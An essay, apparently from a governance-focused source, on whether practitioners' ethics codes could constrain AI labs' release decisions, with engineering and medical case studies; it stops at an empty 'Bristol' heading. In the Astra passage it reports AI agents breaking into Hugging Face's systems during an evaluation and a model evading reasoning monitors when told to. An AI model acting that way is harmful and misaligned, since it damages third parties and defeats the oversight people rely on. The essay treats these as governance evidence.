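# Can practitioners' ethics codes constrain the decisions of AI labs?

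## What is a professional duty, and who decides when an AI model is released?

A professional ethics code is written rules for how members of an occupation should behave, including when an employer wants something unsafe. Engineers, doctors and accountants have worked under such codes for generations. AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They mostly rely on policies they write themselves, yet some of their staff see evidence of a model's dangers before anyone else does.

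Suppose an evaluator at an AI lab is testing what a new model can do before its planned release on Thursday. On Monday, her tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write working attacks on them without human guidance. Her manager accepts the results but thinks the existing safeguards are sufficient. Is she obliged to do anything more, or only allowed to, and would doing so affect Thursday's release?

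### What makes a duty professional

A profession is an occupation whose members use specialised knowledge on behalf of people who can't easily check the work, such as a patient who can't tell whether a dose is right. Members collectively set standards for entry and conduct, and the ethics code covers conduct. On its own, the code is only as binding as membership of the body that issued it, and a member who dislikes the code can often leave.

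A licence is legal permission to practise, which a regulator can withdraw. A doctor who loses it cannot take the same job at another hospital. Some licences also carry a reserved act, a step that the law allows only a licensed person to perform, such as signing an audit opinion. A company can prepare its own accounts, but its managers cannot sign the independent opinion on them, so the auditor can withhold that signature.

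Courts and disciplinary panels judge practitioners against a standard of care, which is roughly the skill and caution a competent colleague would have shown with the same information. A surgeon whose patient dies has not necessarily breached that standard. Following a manager's instructions is a poor defence if a competent colleague would have refused.

Nobody needs a licence to evaluate an AI model, and whether AI work is a profession is open to dispute. This matters because an evaluator who refuses to sign a reassuring summary of her tests might be following a professional duty, applying a company policy, using a legal right or acting on a personal conviction.

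| | Who sets it | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional duty | A professional body or regulator outside the employer | A disciplinary panel, sometimes a court | Membership, or the licence and with it the right to practise anywhere |
| Company policy | The employer, who can also rewrite it | The employer | For staff, discipline or dismissal; for the company, often only embarrassment |
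| Legal right | A legislature or the courts | Courts and agencies, usually after a complaint | The employer pays for violating it; an employee who never uses it pays nothing |
| Personal conviction | The person | The person | A bad conscience |

A right to report a problem is different from a duty to report it. Many whistleblower laws create protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. These laws make speaking up less risky, but they don't penalize silence, whereas a practitioner under a professional duty can lose her livelihood for keeping quiet. She can also tell her manager that she has no choice about speaking up.

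Company policies resemble professional codes in having written standards and reporting lines, but a company can change its own policy. The main policies here are safety frameworks, a lab's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. Anthropic (2026) describes its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, and its version log lists four new versions between late February and late May 2026. According to an older entry, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the revised policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's reason was that rushed tests are worse tests, which is plausible, but a doctor who misses a deadline in the medical code cannot extend it.

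The law has started to make these policies binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the excerpt in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet that law and the European Union's code of practice. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce them enough. A developer that breaks its framework can therefore face legal consequences. But the obligation falls on the developer, and evaluators have no professional licence that could be revoked.

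### Refusing, escalating and reporting

Three of the duties in professional codes bear directly on a release. A duty to refuse requires practitioners not to perform, approve or sign work that breaches the code. For example, a structural engineer who finds that a balcony cannot carry its load declines to seal the drawings. A duty to escalate requires practitioners to take a concern to higher levels of their own organisation. An accountant whose manager wants next year's sales in this year's accounts goes to the finance director, and then to the board's audit committee. A duty to report requires practitioners to tell an authority outside the organisation, as when a doctor informs the medical regulator that a hospital is letting an impaired surgeon operate.

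Refusing to do the work doesn't depend on anyone listening, but it has to happen before the work is finished. By Monday afternoon the evaluator has already run her tests, so there is little left for her to refuse except putting her name on a document. Escalation keeps the company's secrets inside the company, but it depends entirely on whether senior managers listen. Reporting outside the company conflicts with the confidentiality that employees normally owe, and in her case a detailed account of how a model breaks into hardened software would be dangerous to post online. She would need an authority that can receive it securely and understand it.

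### The path of a deployment decision

A deployment decision is a lab's decision to put a model into use, inside the company or for the public. METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and all twelve include some form of accountability measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process in enough detail to trace how an evaluator's finding moves up through the company.

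Before a release, evaluators run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of opening an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the tests are inconclusive, the group can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or outside evaluations.

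For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, what protections exist, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The framework also commits the group to try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

All of this is advice, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. That person can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". That person also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A safety committee of the board can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

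Anthropic's policy, as of July 2026, sets up a different arrangement. Staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's models together, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the outcome afterwards. But both must approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway.

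So where could an individual withhold something?

- Work. The evaluator can decline to run or finish a test. OpenAI's framework requires tests before a covered release, so a gap would put the company in breach of its own rules, but only until a colleague fills it.
- A signature. Neither company's procedure makes release depend on an evaluator's personal sign-off. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to an auditor who can decline to sign, with a company appointment behind the refusal in place of a licence.
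- Information. This is probably where she has most influence, because she helps write the first account of what the model can do. She can refuse to soften it or to leave out a bad result. OpenAI employees can also request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, so a misleading summary risks meeting colleagues who know better.

One newer rule gives staff something like a duty to refuse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when a model in training or testing appears to have violated a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Stopping when in doubt is the opposite of the evaluator's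 position on Monday. But the rule governs activity inside the lab, the teams hold the responsibility jointly, and OpenAI can change the rule.

A real case closely resembles the evaluator's. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Test results had come in over a few days, and the company reached its conclusion overnight, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, acknowledged delays to parts of the model's development and release, and said the strengthened safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later, just under four weeks after the first warning.

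A bad test result can therefore slow a lab down without any professional code. It is harder to say how much the result itself contributed, because OpenAI agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company paused some of its training for two weeks after that incident, and the break-in presumably made managers easier to persuade. OpenAI also released Astra before every concern was resolved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that the model could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instructed it to try. The company added extra monitoring for the release and kept investigating. An evaluator who thought that too risky could have raised a concern, but the chief executive could have gone ahead anyway.

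### Five conditions for a duty to constrain an organisation

A personal duty has a real chance of changing what an organisation does when five things are true.

1. The duty covers the person. A code binds members or licence holders, and the people who matter for a release may be neither. Coverage of the evaluator alone also leaves out the chief executive, who makes the decision.

2. The person has the information. Access is part of this, and so is clarity. Anthropic, explaining its 2026 rewrite, wrote of a "zone of ambiguity" around its capability thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high, and slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had already arrived. An evaluator's finding will often be "we can't rule it out", and a duty that applies only to proven danger would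 never start to bind.

3. The person acts despite the cost. She may lose her job, her shares in the company and her standing with future employers. A non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a present or former employee to criticise the company, can add a legal threat. A professional duty helps here mainly by attaching a cost to silence as well.

4. The organisation cannot easily route around the person. The question is one of substitutability, meaning how easily an organisation can find someone else to do what one person refuses to do. A reserved act lowers it, because the replacement must hold the same licence and answer to the same code. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive can bypass the whole advisory group. Management can also move the evaluators: TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that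 the company had assigned the work of its Preparedness team to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team.

5. Someone with power over the decision responds. Inside a lab that means the chief executive or the board. Outside, it means an authority that can do more than take notes. The companies themselves disagree about how much power an outsider should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed in 2026 that the US government be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's federal proposal could not block one.

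The last two conditions can partly substitute for each other. Refusal depends on the fourth. If nobody else may sign, the release waits even if the chief executive is unpersuaded, at least until someone changes the rules. Escalation and reporting depend on the fifth, since a board that listens can stop a release because an evaluator objects, even if the company could quickly replace that evaluator. As written, the labs' own procedures leave staff depending almost entirely on the fifth. Astra's delay fits that pattern, because the people with authority over the model chose to act on the warning.

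## What must an engineer do when an employer overrides a safety objection?

A structural engineer in the evaluator's position would have written rules to consult. The best known in the United States are in the *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body. Under its first canon, engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Under its fourth, they must act as "faithful agents or trustees" for their employers. Usually an engineer can do both, and more detailed rules cover the times when she can't:

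- If someone overrules her judgment "under circumstances that endanger life or property", she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".
- She may not complete, sign or seal plans that breach the applicable engineering standards. If the employer insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.
- She must keep her employer's information confidential, except where the law or the code itself authorises or requires disclosure.

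The first rule uses "and", so telling the boss isn't enough if some other authority ought to know. Because of the exception in the third rule, confidentiality is no excuse for not telling that authority. But the code doesn't list the appropriate authorities or set a deadline, so an engineer with a launch or an opening day approaching has to work out for herself whom to call.

The duty to notify applies when a design is dangerous, while the ban on sealing applies when it breaches standards. An engineer who believes a design meets every standard but will still kill somebody therefore has a clear duty to notify, but a weaker basis in the text for refusing to seal it.

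When nobody's safety is at stake, an engineer may pursue an objection further but is not obliged to. EZ-PDH's *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, a training course, summarises a ruling by NSPE's ethics board on an engineer at a defence company. He had documented subcontractors' excessive costs and delays, and his employer had rejected his reports. The board decided that he had no duty to keep pressing the issue or to go to an outside authority, though he had a right to do so as a matter of conscience.

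State boards, not NSPE, can take away an engineer's licence. They act under their own laws and rules of conduct, so NSPE's code has the most force where a board has adopted similar rules.

### Canada puts the duty into law

Canadian provinces license engineers too, and some have written the duty to speak up into law. Professional Engineers Ontario's *Professional Misconduct* sets out the regulation that defines misconduct in that province. An engineer commits misconduct if she fails to correct or report a situation that she believes may endanger the public. If a "non-technical authority" overrules her on work she is responsible for, it is also misconduct not to present the likely consequences clearly to her employer. Breaching Ontario's code of ethics isn't misconduct in itself, so an engineer risks losing her licence only if she also breaches the regulation.

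British Columbia has gone further on reporting. Its Professional Governance Act requires registrants, the province's term for licensed practitioners, to promptly report a colleague whose work they reasonably believe may pose a risk of significant harm (Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance, 2024). The duty applies even if another Act prohibits them from disclosing the information. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Duty to Report* explains that the engineers' own code extends the duty to illegal or unethical decisions by anyone, including firms. An engineer who fails to report may face discipline, and anyone who retaliates against an engineer for reporting commits an offence.

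According to the same office's *Duty to Report Guidance* (2022), the Act requires regulatory bodies to make reporting an ethical responsibility in their codes, so the engineers' regulator could not have left it out. The Act also requires the codes to cover significant risks that come from firms and employers as well as from fellow practitioners. Its ban on retaliation applies to employers too. NSPE's code has no protection against reprisals, which is unsurprising because a membership body can't bind its members' employers.

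### The seal, and the engineers who don't need one

An engineer's seal is a stamp that identifies her and her licence. By putting it on a drawing, she accepts responsibility for work that she prepared or checked. Only a licensed engineer can give this approval because the law limits who may do the work behind it. Ontario's *Professional Engineers Act* (1990) forbids anyone without a licence to practise professional engineering, which it defines to include evaluating and advising as well as design. Unlicensed staff can do such work if a professional engineer assumes responsibility for it, so a company that has them draw a bridge still needs an engineer to answer for the work.

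An employer can still look for a more obliging engineer. Canadian Lawyer describes a 2017 case from British Columbia, before the current Act, in which an engineer named Stewart declined to approve some welded crane parts. On a later visit he was "flabbergasted" to find the same parts apparently ready for use. Another engineer had certified them, relying on a FaceTime call and a report from two people who weren't professional engineers. Stewart complained to the regulator only after it told him he had a duty to, and a disciplinary case followed.

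Stewart's refusal did not keep the parts out of use, because the crane company found another engineer. But that engineer could also lose their licence, and the regulator could act once it knew what had happened. The duty to refuse was not enough without the duty to report, which Stewart apparently didn't know he had.

The great majority of American engineers have no licence, according to the trade magazine Design World, because state laws contain an "industrial exemption" for engineers employed by private firms that make products. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts exemptions of some kind in 53 states and territories. An engineer who designs a car's brakes for the company that sells the car usually doesn't need a licence, though a consultant who designs a public bridge does. Ontario's exemption is narrower, covering machinery that an employer uses in its own facilities to make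 products, but not the products themselves.

Engineers disagree about whether the exemption is a mistake. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2014) supported it, arguing that licensing would burden engineers and companies without making the public any safer. It also objected that state boards make it hard to use one state's licence in another, and offered to reconsider if they fixed that. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for abolishing the exemption because NSPE thinks somebody in the decision chain should have a duty to safety that overrides everything else. NSPE has an obvious interest in more people holding licences, but it is right about the consequence of the exemption. An exempt engineer can subscribe to any code, including the separate codes for software engineers, but because she doesn't need a licence, a state board can't stop her from practising by revoking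 one.

### Challenger: the objection stopped halfway up

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch might take place at about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters. The worst leak of hot gas past a seal had happened on the coldest earlier launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C).

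According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended by teleconference that evening that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company's engineers briefly had something close to a veto.

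Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly showed photographs of soot from earlier flights. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided among themselves to recommend launching, and one of them, Joe Kilminster, signed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

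Under NSPE's current wording, which postdates the accident, the engineers had met the first half of their duty, because their employer and their client's project managers knew of the danger. But they had not notified any "other authority". Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director added that they would not have launched if they had had the temperature information, and the Commission thought a launch "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

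Nobody told the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger that engineers had objected. Boisjoly testified that he saw "no point" in doing more, because management had the right to take an engineer's input and then decide. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation to launch, nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing until NASA's managers told him that it wasn't his concern. Around midnight, those managers telephoned the head of the shuttle programme about the ships that would recover the boosters, but apparently never mentioned the O-rings.

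It is a lot to ask a contractor's engineer in Utah to go over the heads of both his employer and his client about ten hours before the launch. The evidence was also thin. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Lund said afterwards that the company had slipped into trying to prove the motor would fail, when it normally had to show that the motor was ready to fly. NSPE's rule suits this situation because it applies when someone overrules an engineer's judgment and doesn't require her to prove anything.

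The signature requirement was no safeguard either. McDonald later said he had refused to sign the launch recommendation, but Kilminster was the one who normally signed the company's readiness papers, and the procedure the Commission describes did not require a licensed engineer's seal.

NASA redesigned the joint only after seven deaths and a public inquiry, and did not fly another shuttle until September 1988. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified, then restored him when members of Congress protested. Publicity got him reinstated, which no professional body could have done. Boisjoly left the company. The Online Ethics Center records that the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award in 1988, while AmericaSpace's obituary, *A Catastrophe of the Highest Order* (2012), notes that his actions brought him condemnation as well as praise.

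A professional code probably didn't prompt any of the objections. In the testimony the Commission quotes, the engineers talk about soot, temperature and management's right to decide, but they don't mention a code. They objected because they knew the joint and were frightened for the flight. A code might have helped most after management overruled them, by making clear to Boisjoly that management's right to decide did not end his own duty.

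### Citicorp Center: nobody overruled the engineer

Teachers of engineering ethics like to compare Citicorp Center with Challenger because the building is still standing. Most of the story comes from Joe Morgenstern's 1995 article in *The New Yorker*, which deserves some caution because it relied heavily on the engineer's own recollections.

William LeMessurier was the structural engineer for the Manhattan tower, which rests on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, the year after it opened, a student's question led him to recheck how it would behave in winds that struck it diagonally. He had also learned that the builders had bolted joints he had meant them to weld, a change his firm had accepted. Considering both, he concluded that a severe storm could bring the building down.

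At that point hardly anyone else understood the danger. LeMessurier told his insurers and the architect, and then the bank's executives, who agreed to repairs. City officials also learned of the problem. Welders strengthened the joints at night over the following months. LeMessurier's insurers paid the bank a settlement, and he kept both his practice and his reputation.

NSPE's code would have required roughly what LeMessurier did, since it puts public safety first and obliges engineers to acknowledge their errors. But the rule about being overruled never applied, because his client listened. We can't know what he would have done if the bank had told him to drop the matter.

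By his own account, the engineer acted partly out of conscience. He also had liability to consider, since investigators would have traced a collapse to his office, and the bank had staff and money in the tower. Both had reason to act without pressure from a professional board. Publicity played no part, because a newspaper strike helped keep the story quiet and the public statements played down the danger. Those statements are hard to reconcile with the code, which requires engineers' statements to be truthful and include all relevant information.

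Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later recalculated the wind loads and doubted that diagonal winds were as dangerous as LeMessurier had thought. He was still right to act on the calculation he had. But the case is better evidence that an engineer can be heard when his client shares the risk than that an ethics code saved a building.

### Boeing: acting for the regulator on the company's payroll

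Unlike the engineers at Thiokol, some engineers at Boeing had an official role that connected them to the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers, known as authorized representatives, check on its behalf that designs comply with its rules. They work for the agency in this role, but the manufacturer still pays them.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor at a time. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, traces what the representatives knew:

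- In 2013, one of them agreed with a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2015, a representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble.
- In 2016, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and about bad sensor data. Boeing did not properly address them, and the representative did not tell the FAA.
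- Four representatives knew that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, a condition the pilot found "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

Bad sensor data and repeated activation were central to both crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The FAA was clearly the appropriate outside authority in this case, since the representatives were already acting for it. Under NSPE's rule, an engineer whose warning about a lethal fault had been ignored would have had a strong reason to call the FAA. But the industrial exemption meant that Boeing's engineers generally didn't need a licence, and the committee acknowledged that staying silent didn't break the FAA's own rules in every case. Refusing to approve the design would also have been awkward to justify, because a rule against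 approving non-compliant designs doesn't apply to a compliant one, and Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reported.

The representatives also had reason to be careful. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Their authority came with their jobs at Boeing, unlike an engineer's licence, which she keeps when she changes jobs. They could not count on the FAA to back them up either. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, and in a later draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

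Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the Boeing factory that built the MAX, did not have this special role but went further. In June 2018 he emailed the factory's general manager that his "internal warning bells" were going off about production pressure. When they met, Pierson said that the military would have paused production over such problems. By his account, the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson later testified to Congress. He was a retired naval officer and seems to have acted on conscience and experience. The committee's findings do not name the representatives, so it is difficult to say what happened to them.

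After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, and the FAA allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020. A month later Congress passed a law that forbids supervisors at large aircraft manufacturers from interfering with employees doing the FAA's work, and gives the agency a say in choosing those employees. Like the changes at NASA, these followed deaths and intense publicity. But Congress at least recognized that an engineer who represents the public inside a company needs protection from that company.

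### Disputes that never become visible

Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that famous cases are a biased sample, because successful uses of a code rarely attract attention. If an engineer refuses to seal a drawing and her client pays for a thicker beam, there is no failure for a commission to investigate. NSPE goes further, arguing that licensing has worked well enough to make the public complacent, and that states and federal agencies then add exemptions.

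The mechanism is believable, and the crane case illustrates it. If the company had repaired the parts when Stewart refused to approve them, nobody outside would have heard about the disagreement. But we would also expect to see no disputes if engineers ignored the code, and NSPE's position statement on exemptions gives no accident figures that could distinguish the two explanations. Comparing licensed with exempt engineers would be the natural test, but the results would be hard to interpret. Buildings have inspectors and building codes as well as sealed drawings, and aircraft have a federal regulator, so a difference in safety could come from any of these.

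The reply is probably right about buildings but much weaker for Thiokol or Boeing. Quiet prevention works because the client can foresee a refusal and knows it would be expensive. A developer who needs an engineer's seal before construction can start has good reason to settle the argument early. Thiokol's managers needed only the signature of Kilminster, a fellow manager.

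## When have health professionals' duties changed what institutions did?

Doctors also have duties to refuse, escalate and report. The effects of refusing are easiest to see in executions, because three US states have needed a doctor by a fixed date and failed to find one.

### What the medical codes require

The best-known American rules come from the American Medical Association (AMA), a membership body. Under *Capital Punishment*, an opinion in its code of ethics, doctors may hold any view on the death penalty but "must not participate" in an execution. Participation includes injecting the drugs, monitoring the prisoner's vital signs, giving technical advice and attending as a physician. A doctor may certify the death, but only after someone else has declared the prisoner dead. Because the list is so detailed, a prison official can't easily argue that a particular task doesn't count as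 participation.

According to the American Medical Association's *Reporting Incompetent or Unethical Behaviors by Colleagues*, doctors who strongly suspect that a colleague's conduct threatens patients should first tell the clinical authorities, such as the hospital's peer review body. If the threat is immediate, they should go straight to the state licensing board. If the conduct continues after they report it, they should report it to a higher authority.

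Britain's General Medical Council writes the standards for doctors and keeps the register of those who may practise. Its guidance, *Raising and acting on concerns about patient safety*, requires doctors to speak up about dangerous policies and systems as well as dangerous colleagues. They don't have to wait for proof, and they must not sign a contract that restricts them from raising safety concerns. Unlike NSPE's code, the guidance specifies whom doctors should approach. They normally start with a manager or medical director. They go to a regulator if local managers are part of the problem or haven't done enough, or if patients face an immediate serious risk that the regulator could act on. A doctor who has tried all this and still thinks patients are in danger can consider going public, after taking advice and without breaching patients' confidentiality.

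The GMC can strike a doctor who ignores it off the register, whereas the harshest penalty in the American Medical Association's *Discipline & Medicine* (2022) is expulsion from membership. Expulsion wouldn't stop a doctor from practising, and only about a fifth of American doctors were members when Alper examined the AMA's influence in *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* (2009). As in engineering, state boards control the licences and apply their own rules. Alper read those rules for all 50 states and found that only seven states with the death penalty referred to the AMA's code.

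### California couldn't find anyone to do it

California planned to execute Michael Morales at 12:01 a.m. on 21 February 2006. Its method used a barbiturate to make the prisoner unconscious, a drug to paralyse him and another to stop his heart. If the barbiturate failed, he would be in agony and unable to show it. State records suggested that at least six earlier prisoners might have been conscious. A federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, therefore required the state either to use the barbiturate alone or to have someone trained in anaesthesia confirm that Morales was unconscious before the other drugs went in.

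The state kept all three drugs. According to Human Rights Watch's *Case Study*, the state first proposed that the prison warden do the checking, although he had no medical background. The judge rejected that proposal, and officials then found two anaesthesiologists who were willing to attend.

Both withdrew hours before the execution, after an appeals court opinion implied that they would have to step in personally if Morales woke up or felt pain. "Any such intervention would clearly be medically unethical", they wrote in a statement quoted in Silberner's *California Indefinitely Postpones Execution* (2006). Fogel then allowed the state to use the barbiturate alone if a licensed medical professional injected it. San Quentin prison couldn't find a doctor, a nurse or anyone else with a suitable licence, according to the Associated Press' *California delays execution* (2006), and called off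 the execution.

The AMA's code deserves at most part of the credit. The two anaesthesiologists had already agreed to monitor a prisoner, which the AMA forbids, and Alper notes that doctors had monitored heart rate and breathing at all eleven of California's lethal injections. The two also had little reason to fear for their licences, because a California court had ruled in 1998 that the legislature could not have meant to provide for doctors at executions and also expose them to discipline for taking part. They seem to have refused because they saw a moral difference between watching and intervening. Their refusal stopped the state because of the judge's order, without which the warden could have done the checking.

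After a longer hearing, Fogel found in *Morales v. Tilton* that California's use of lethal injection was "broken, but it can be fixed". The state has not scheduled an execution since, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*. The refusal explains only the beginning of that period. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman* describes long disputes over new procedures, a state agency's rejection of a one-drug method in 2016 and the governor's moratorium in 2019.

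### Missouri and North Carolina changed the rules

In June 2006 another federal judge ordered Missouri to use a board-certified anaesthesiologist in executions. He was worried partly because the doctor who mixed the state's drugs had dyslexia and got confused by numbers. Officials wrote to 298 anaesthesiologists in Missouri and southern Illinois, and none accepted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missouri Says It Can't Find Execution Doctor*. The president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists had urged its 40,000 members to "steer clear".

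So the state tried to change the requirement instead. It proposed that "qualified medical personnel" check whether the prisoner was unconscious, and admitted that an emergency medical technician might have to fill some medical roles. The judge rejected the plan, but Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Crawford* records that an appeals court accepted it in June 2007. By 2008 Missouri had also added an anaesthesiologist to its execution team, even though nearly 300 specialists had not taken the job. It executed Michael Taylor, the prisoner who had brought the case, in 2014.

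In January 2007 the North Carolina Medical Board declared in *Capital Punishment* that taking part in executions breached medical ethics. State law required a doctor to be present, so the board tolerated presence alone, but it warned that doctors who did anything more to help might face discipline, which put their licences at risk. According to American Medical News (2009), no other board in the country had made breaching the AMA's opinion on executions punishable.

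The warning had an effect within weeks. WRAL's *Medical Board* reported that a judge halted several executions that month, citing the conflict between the board's policy and state law. Officials then adopted a procedure that required a doctor to monitor the prisoner's vital signs, which the board had specifically forbidden. On 6 March the state told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman on 9 March because no doctor would risk discipline. The court cancelled the execution, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*.

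The state sued the board the same day and won in the trial court that September. On 1 May 2009 the state's supreme court upheld the decision by four votes to three, holding that the board could not contradict a law that required a doctor's presence. The Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation* reports that the dissenting justices argued only the legislature could narrow the board's powers. Other litigation kept the state from resuming executions, so we don't know whether doctors would have volunteered once their licences were safe.

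Other states protected their doctors before anyone could try the same thing. Alper describes laws that bar medical boards from disciplining doctors over executions. Illinois passed one of the earliest after a 1994 complaint about doctors willing to help execute the serial killer John Wayne Gacy. At least eight states declared that lethal injection isn't the practice of medicine, and many concealed the identities of the doctors who took part. As of 2009, no medical board had disciplined a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection.

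Under the American Board of Anesthesiology's *Capital Punishment*, anaesthesiologists who take part in a lethal injection can lose their specialist certification, a penalty that doesn't depend on state licensing law. They could still practise medicine, but Missouri's judge had asked for this certification. According to Corrections1, the board had not yet disciplined anyone, but an anaesthesiologist who had advised prison officials on doses said the policy would be a deterrent.

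Some doctors think the AMA's ban is unethical. David Waisel, an anaesthesiologist whom Alper cites, argues that keeping doctors away makes a botched execution more likely. Carlo Musso, who has assisted at executions in Georgia, compares a condemned prisoner to a patient dying of cancer and doesn't want to abandon him. But Jack Lewin, then head of the California Medical Association, argued in 2006 that prisoners can't trust a doctor who may treat them for years and then help to kill them. Waisel's argument seems strongest in a state like Missouri, where the execution would eventually happen anyway with less qualified staff. It is weaker in California, where the doctors' absence stopped the execution.

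### Psychologists and interrogations

When members of one profession refuse to take part, an institution can also turn to another profession. In June 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would seek advice on interrogating detainees from psychologists but not from psychiatrists, according to Psychiatric News' *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations* (2006). The American Psychiatric Association had just opposed its members' participation, while the American Psychological Association still allowed its members to take part.

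A small group of psychologists accused the American Psychological Association of helping to legitimise torture, and the association denied this for nearly a decade, as Aschwanden recounts in *Psychologists Enact Interrogation Ban* (2015). After the journalist James Risen published a book on the subject in 2014, the association commissioned an independent review by the lawyer David Hoffman. He found that some of its officials had coordinated with Defense Department psychologists without disclosing it, which led to looser ethical guidance for military psychologists, according to a letter from the association (American Psychological Association, 2015). The military therefore did not need to overrule the profession's ethics, because some of the people responsible for them had helped keep them permissive.

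In August 2015 the association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. Within months, General John Kelly, whose command oversaw the prison at Guantánamo Bay, ordered psychologists to withdraw from a wide range of activities with detainees. Pentagon officials said the new rules were the reason, as Risen reported in *U.S. curbs psychologists at Guantanamo* (2016).

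The Defense Department also asked the association to lift the ban, warning that the ban could make psychologists harder to recruit and keep. It wanted confirmation that the association's views were "a matter of policy, not an ethical mandate", according to the ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations*. The department presumably cared about the distinction because a psychologist who breaches an ethical rule may have to answer to a licensing board.

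This is good evidence that a professional ban can change who does a job, even in the military, but much weaker evidence that the ban changed how anyone questioned detainees. The ban also came more than a decade after the abuses that had alarmed its supporters, when the military had far less to give up by following it than it would have had in 2002.

### Bristol, where a doctor's warnings failed

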